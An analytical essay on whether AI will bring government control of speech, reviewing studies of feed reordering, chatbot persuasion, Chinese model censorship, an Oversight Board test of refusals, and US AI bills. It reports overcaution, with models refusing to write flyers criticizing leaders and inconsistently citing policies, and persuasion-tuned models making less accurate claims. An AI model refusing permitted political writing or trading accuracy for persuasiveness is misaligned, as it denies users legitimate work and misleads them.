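Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues studied 1,256 X users who agreed to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic behavior. For ten days, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more. Their feelings toward the opposing party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, in the direction the researchers expected. The effect was about the same for Republicans and Democrats.

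Ten days of reordering produced a small but measurable change of two points. A platform could do the same to hundreds of millions of people for years without asking them, though it is unknown whether the effect would keep growing. The researchers targeted hostility rather than a political position, but someone could give the model different instructions and use much the same software to bury one side's arguments. This is the best evidence for Siegel's third change, and a few academics produced it without X's cooperation.

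Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup shifted participants' opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

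These results are worrying, but they don't support the mechanism Siegel proposed. He thought the power to persuade would come from dossiers on each person, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual made relatively little difference. A government that wanted to persuade people with chatbots might need only control over how a company trains its model, not surveillance. The participants also knew they were in a study and had agreed to talk politics. Outside an experiment, people can close a chatbot they find preachy, but they may never notice that their feed has been reordered.

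### China

China's government has the power over platforms and AI companies that Siegel fears Washington will acquire, so Chinese chatbots are a useful test. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

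The refusals show that a state can get its companies to build political censorship into AI, where it works on every user at once and no human censor has to read the question. But a person who asks about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and gets no answer can tell that something is off-limits. The short and inaccurate answers are closer to what Siegel has in mind, because a reader who doesn't already know the subject can't tell what is missing. Pan and Xu could tell because they had uncensored models for comparison.

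## Who controls AI systems and what they may say

Chinese chatbots avoid discussing Tiananmen Square because the Chinese state holds developers responsible for what their models write. American developers also decide which questions their models will answer, but no law gives the US government the same power over those decisions. Siegel's argument that AI will bring lasting control of speech ends with the claim that American officials could get that power anyway by pressuring a handful of companies.

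A developer can shape a chatbot's answers at every stage of building it. The developer first chooses the text the model learns from. People or other models then rate sample answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind that scored well. The developer writes the guidelines for those ratings, so if the guidelines favor refusing a certain kind of request, the model learns to refuse it. The developer can also add hidden instructions to every conversation and run separate filters that block particular questions or answers.

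Companies build products on models from other developers, and those products often refuse the same requests as the original model. One change to a developer's guidelines could affect a search tool, a homework app and an office assistant at once, and there would be no deleted post for anyone to notice. Users have some protection because developers compete and anyone can download and retrain certain models.

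The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of whether governments' restrictions on speech already affect what chatbots write. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech, but 14% of those about countries that permit it. The researchers sent their requests from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws didn't apply to them. Google's Gemini 3 Pro still declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai laws against insulting him. Some models cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump and King Charles III.

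The Board couldn't determine the cause. Someone may have restricted the models deliberately, but a model could also have learned to avoid criticizing the Thai king from its training text, which probably contains many warnings about such criticism and few examples of it. That would still be bad for users, though no official would have ordered it. The results also show no sign that American officials shaped the models to protect themselves.

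### The claim that AI safety is content policy

Some Republicans and free-speech advocates think American officials had already begun trying to control what AI systems say. In December 2024 the Republican staff of a House Judiciary subcommittee published a report that called AI censorship's "next frontier". Representative Harriet Hageman (2026), in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, quotes the report's main charge, that the Biden administration had pressed AI companies to "advance equity", stop "algorithmic discrimination" and reduce "harmful and biased outputs", and that the companies "raced to comply".

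The argument is that the words "safety" and "harm" can be stretched to cover many things. If a regulator can define an unwelcome opinion as harmful, a company can train its model to avoid that opinion and call this a safety measure. Greg Lukianoff (2024), who heads the nonpartisan free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, warned the same subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Greg Lukianoff* about a few people using "safety" or "alignment" to justify deciding what everyone else may say or ask.

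The phrases in the House report cover different things. "Algorithmic discrimination" usually means that a program turns people down for a loan or a job because of their race or sex, which civil rights law already forbids. "Harmful and biased outputs" concerns speech more directly, since someone has to decide which answers are biased. The report also objected to companies letting the government inspect models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let an institute in the Commerce Department do this. Checking whether a model will help make nerve gas doesn't involve judging anyone's opinions, but an inspector could use the same access to judge them.

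The Senate Commerce Committee had a better argument, based on precedent. It urged members of Congress designing AI agencies to remember CISA, which Congress had created with broad bipartisan support to protect national security. Two years later, CISA was forwarding complaints about Americans' posts, even though the law did not call for censorship.

Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* goes much further and accuses the movement of building "the infrastructure for automated censorship". It cites Anthropic, which it says takes guidance from a progressive philosopher whose values are foreign to America's founding ideas. If so, the company's models may have a political slant, as many newspapers do. That would be a reason to use a different chatbot, but it isn't evidence of state control.

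Siegel does not make the claim about AI safety in the parts of his essay about AI or in his interview with Karetny. He comes closest near the end of the essay, where he describes the "siren song" of machines that "promise to optimize our lives and make us safer". He was warning about software that would protect people from false information, while Hageman and the House staff were worried about rules for the software itself.

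Rep. Harriet Hageman introduced the Preventing AI Censorship Act in June 2026. It would let citizens sue a federal employee who gets an AI provider to suppress or alter answers because of the viewpoint they express, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026). Citizens could also sue federal employees who have a model's training data changed for that purpose, cut off a user over politics, or collect people's prompts in order to punish lawful expression. Employees would be liable even if they only "encourage" a company to do these things. Current law usually lets officials try to persuade a company as long as they don't threaten it, so the bill would forbid much that is now legal.

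The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a broader bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, would create a right to sue over jawboning in general. Under either bill, people would probably still struggle to prove that an official had harmed them, since someone who gets a slanted answer from a chatbot may never learn that it once answered differently.

### Sorting four rules

Defenders of AI safety rules reply that most of these rules concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI, not opinions. Each side can point to real rules that fit its description. A viewpoint rule treats speech differently according to the opinion it expresses, while a dangerous-capability rule limits what an AI system may help people do, such as build a weapon, regardless of their opinions.

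| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | Dangerous-capability rule |
| Executive order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Supply models that are truthful and ideologically neutral | Viewpoint rule |
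| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 version | OpenAI's own models | Serve what people value, within firm limits | Mixture |
| MONITOR Act, a 2026 proposal | Developers of advanced models | Get federal approval before release | Dangerous-capability rule |

SB 53 best supports the defenders. California's legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. The definition leaves out information that people could already find elsewhere, and the law doesn't stop a chatbot from insulting politicians.

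The executive order is harder to classify because it calls for neutrality. But President Trump named only one set of ideas as a threat to neutrality, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), citing concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A company that wants federal business therefore knows which opinions might lose it a contract. The government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what others say, and the order lets a developer meet part of the requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model. Still, a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so a purchasing rule could change the answers that the public gets.

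Hageman also supports this kind of rule. Her earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5315* (2025), would allow agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". An official enforcing it might have to press a company to change its model's answers because of the ideology they express. According to the terms her office published, her 2026 bill would let citizens sue a federal employee for doing that.

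OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2026 version has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Refusing to help with a biological weapon is about capability, but deciding whether an answer about immigration is honest, or whether a joke does harm, can easily involve a political opinion. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but it makes a political slant harder to trace, because there may be no written instruction behind it. However, the Spec is a private company's policy, and the First Amendment doesn't stop OpenAI from having one.

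The MONITOR Act, proposed by the California Democrat Adam Schiff, is aimed at dangerous models, not opinions, but it would give officials more leverage than the other three. A company waiting for permission to release its main product would have a strong reason to cooperate if someone at the regulator complained about its chatbot's answers on an election, even if the complaint didn't mention the permission.

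The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw a similar danger in a bill that relied on "voluntary" standards. It argued that such standards can become mandatory in practice once government purchasing or legal liability depends on them, and that developers might then treat less lawful speech as safe. That gives Congress a reason to write capability rules as narrowly as California did, with named harms and a high threshold.

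Some conservatives, however, want federal rules on the viewpoints AI systems present. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Marsha Blackburn promotes a draft law that would ensure AI platforms "promote viewpoint diversity". Someone would have to decide which viewpoints were missing. The House report was right that a government could use AI rules to control opinions, but the federal measures that deal most directly with opinions now come from the report's own political side.

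### What closed and what the government does now

Much of the apparatus Siegel described in 2023 no longer exists. Congress ended the Global Engagement Center's funding in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed what was left in April 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. CISA still exists but stopped its work on election misinformation, and NSF cancelled grants for research on false claims.

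In his book, Siegel credits Trump with having "demolished the central mechanisms of information control", according to Compact. He also writes that Trump maintained a state of emergency to pursue targets on the left, and that much of the technical infrastructure was dormant but intact. He told Karetny that the settlement of the Missouri case was "a sign of rollback", but Chicago's Morning Answer's *Jacob Siegel's New Book Argues the Internet Became a Government Surveillance Tool* reports his fear that the system could return quickly if a Democrat wins in 2028. The Washington Examiner's *The decline and fall of the information state (for now)* quotes the book's closing warning that "the outline of a new one takes shape".

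Siegel's concern about 2028 already has an example in Rubio's cable of March 2026, which was written during a war with Iran and told embassies to start campaigns against foreign propaganda. The reviewer for Compact doubts that these campaigns will stay foreign. He points to a 1996 report, cited in Siegel's book, in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, predicted that the internet would make foreign and domestic threats impossible to separate. The reviewer also questions whether the information state was ever dormant under Trump. While Elon Musk had an office in the White House, he publicized its work on X, where the algorithm favored his own posts. Siegel writes that public life became freer once the government stopped directing the platforms' algorithms, but Musk hardly needed such direction, since he owned X while working for the government.

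The State Department has also used AI to search for people's political opinions. Axios reported in March 2025 that the department's "Catch and Revoke" program would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, so that officials could find people who appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. This is the closest the federal government has come to Siegel's forecast that AI would prevent unwelcome speech. Students who know about the program have a reason not to post, even though the software removes nothing. This kind of prevention works through fear, so people have to know about it, whereas Siegel expected them not to notice. A federal judge in Boston ruled in September 2025 that the wider campaign to deport noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment.

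Critics say that the people who denounced censorship now practice it. In February 2025, House Judiciary Committee Democrats accused the Trump administration of intimidating the press and silencing dissent (*Committee Democrats Sound the Alarm on Trump and Shadow President Musk*, 2025). Masnick (2026), in *Censorship industrial complex*, argues that no such complex existed until the people who invented the idea took power. He draws on an investigation by Type Investigations and MIT Technology Review, which found that the administration had used its war on censorship to justify travel bans and sanctions. The visa program is strong evidence for his claim that such a complex exists now. He goes too far in claiming that there was none before, because CISA did help start the EIP and did pass complaints to platforms.

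The federal government has also pressured an AI developer over its rules. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands in a dispute over safety standards and the possible use of its models for domestic mass surveillance. According to The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand*, the administration banned federal contracts with the company, which sued. A philosopher writing in the Miami Herald noted that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon within hours, and that Anthropic dropped the binding principles in its main safety policy during the dispute.

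That dispute was about how the government could use a model, not about the public's chatbots. But it complicates the claim that AI safety is a cover for state control, because officials wanted fewer safety rules and a developer's rules hindered surveillance. It also shows that competition is a weak protection, since a rival was ready to replace the company that refused the government's terms.

### From experts to a pharaoh

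In Siegel's 2023 essay, AI replaces the people who censor but leaves their bosses in charge. He called those bosses a ruling class, a national oligarchy whose members shared the same manners and schooling and believed that only they could be trusted with power. By 2026 he thought AI would make such a class unnecessary. "AI doesn't produce an administrative class," he told Karetny in the Ralph Bunche Institute interview. He expects "Pharaonic power", held by one winner instead of a group of experts.

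Siegel also expects power to be justified differently. The experts claimed to be rational, whereas he thinks AI will appeal to people by doing things they can't understand and will have a more intimate place in their lives. The result would be "a politics of warring gods", which is hard to reconcile with a contest that has a single winner.

Siegel did not tell Karetny who the pharaoh would be, but Musk is one candidate. On the podcast Other Life, Siegel discussed the possibility that Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, had gathered government data for Grok, Musk's chatbot. So far, though, no single company dominates. The Oversight Board could test models from five companies, and the Pentagon could replace a supplier in an afternoon. AI also seems to be creating work for administrators. People have to write the Model Spec and assess catastrophic risks under SB 53, and officials would have to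 approve new models under the MONITOR Act. Siegel describes the present as a transition, so this evidence doesn't refute him, but he gives little reason to expect the experts to disappear.

Siegel has also changed his remedy. At the 2023 Senate hearing he agreed that the law should keep government from using AI to limit protected speech. He now thinks legal limits on government are not enough while surveillance remains profitable on the internet. "What are the material incentives of the internet?" he asked Karetny. He complained that Musk rewards AI-made propaganda and fake journalism on X, and said this was not free speech, although no official had ordered it.

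Siegel didn't tell Karetny which incentives he would change, or how. A strict limit on collecting personal data would fit his diagnosis and might make feeds less manipulative. It would do less about chatbots, since the persuasion experiments found that tailoring arguments to each person added little to their persuasiveness. He also wants "digital borders" to keep foreigners from joining Americans' political conversations at will. Enforcing them would require sorting foreign voices from American ones, and he originally complained that officials who tried this ended up treating Americans as foreign agents.

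Siegel's argument has changed greatly since 2023. His essay that year blamed an alliance of officials, companies and nonprofits that it said broke the Constitution, and courts and elections could in principle stop that alliance. Someone persuaded by the essay could support Hageman's bill and expect it to solve much of the problem. In the 2026 version, the bill would hardly matter, because the ruler Siegel now fears could own the AI system and would not need to ask a company to change the system's answers.
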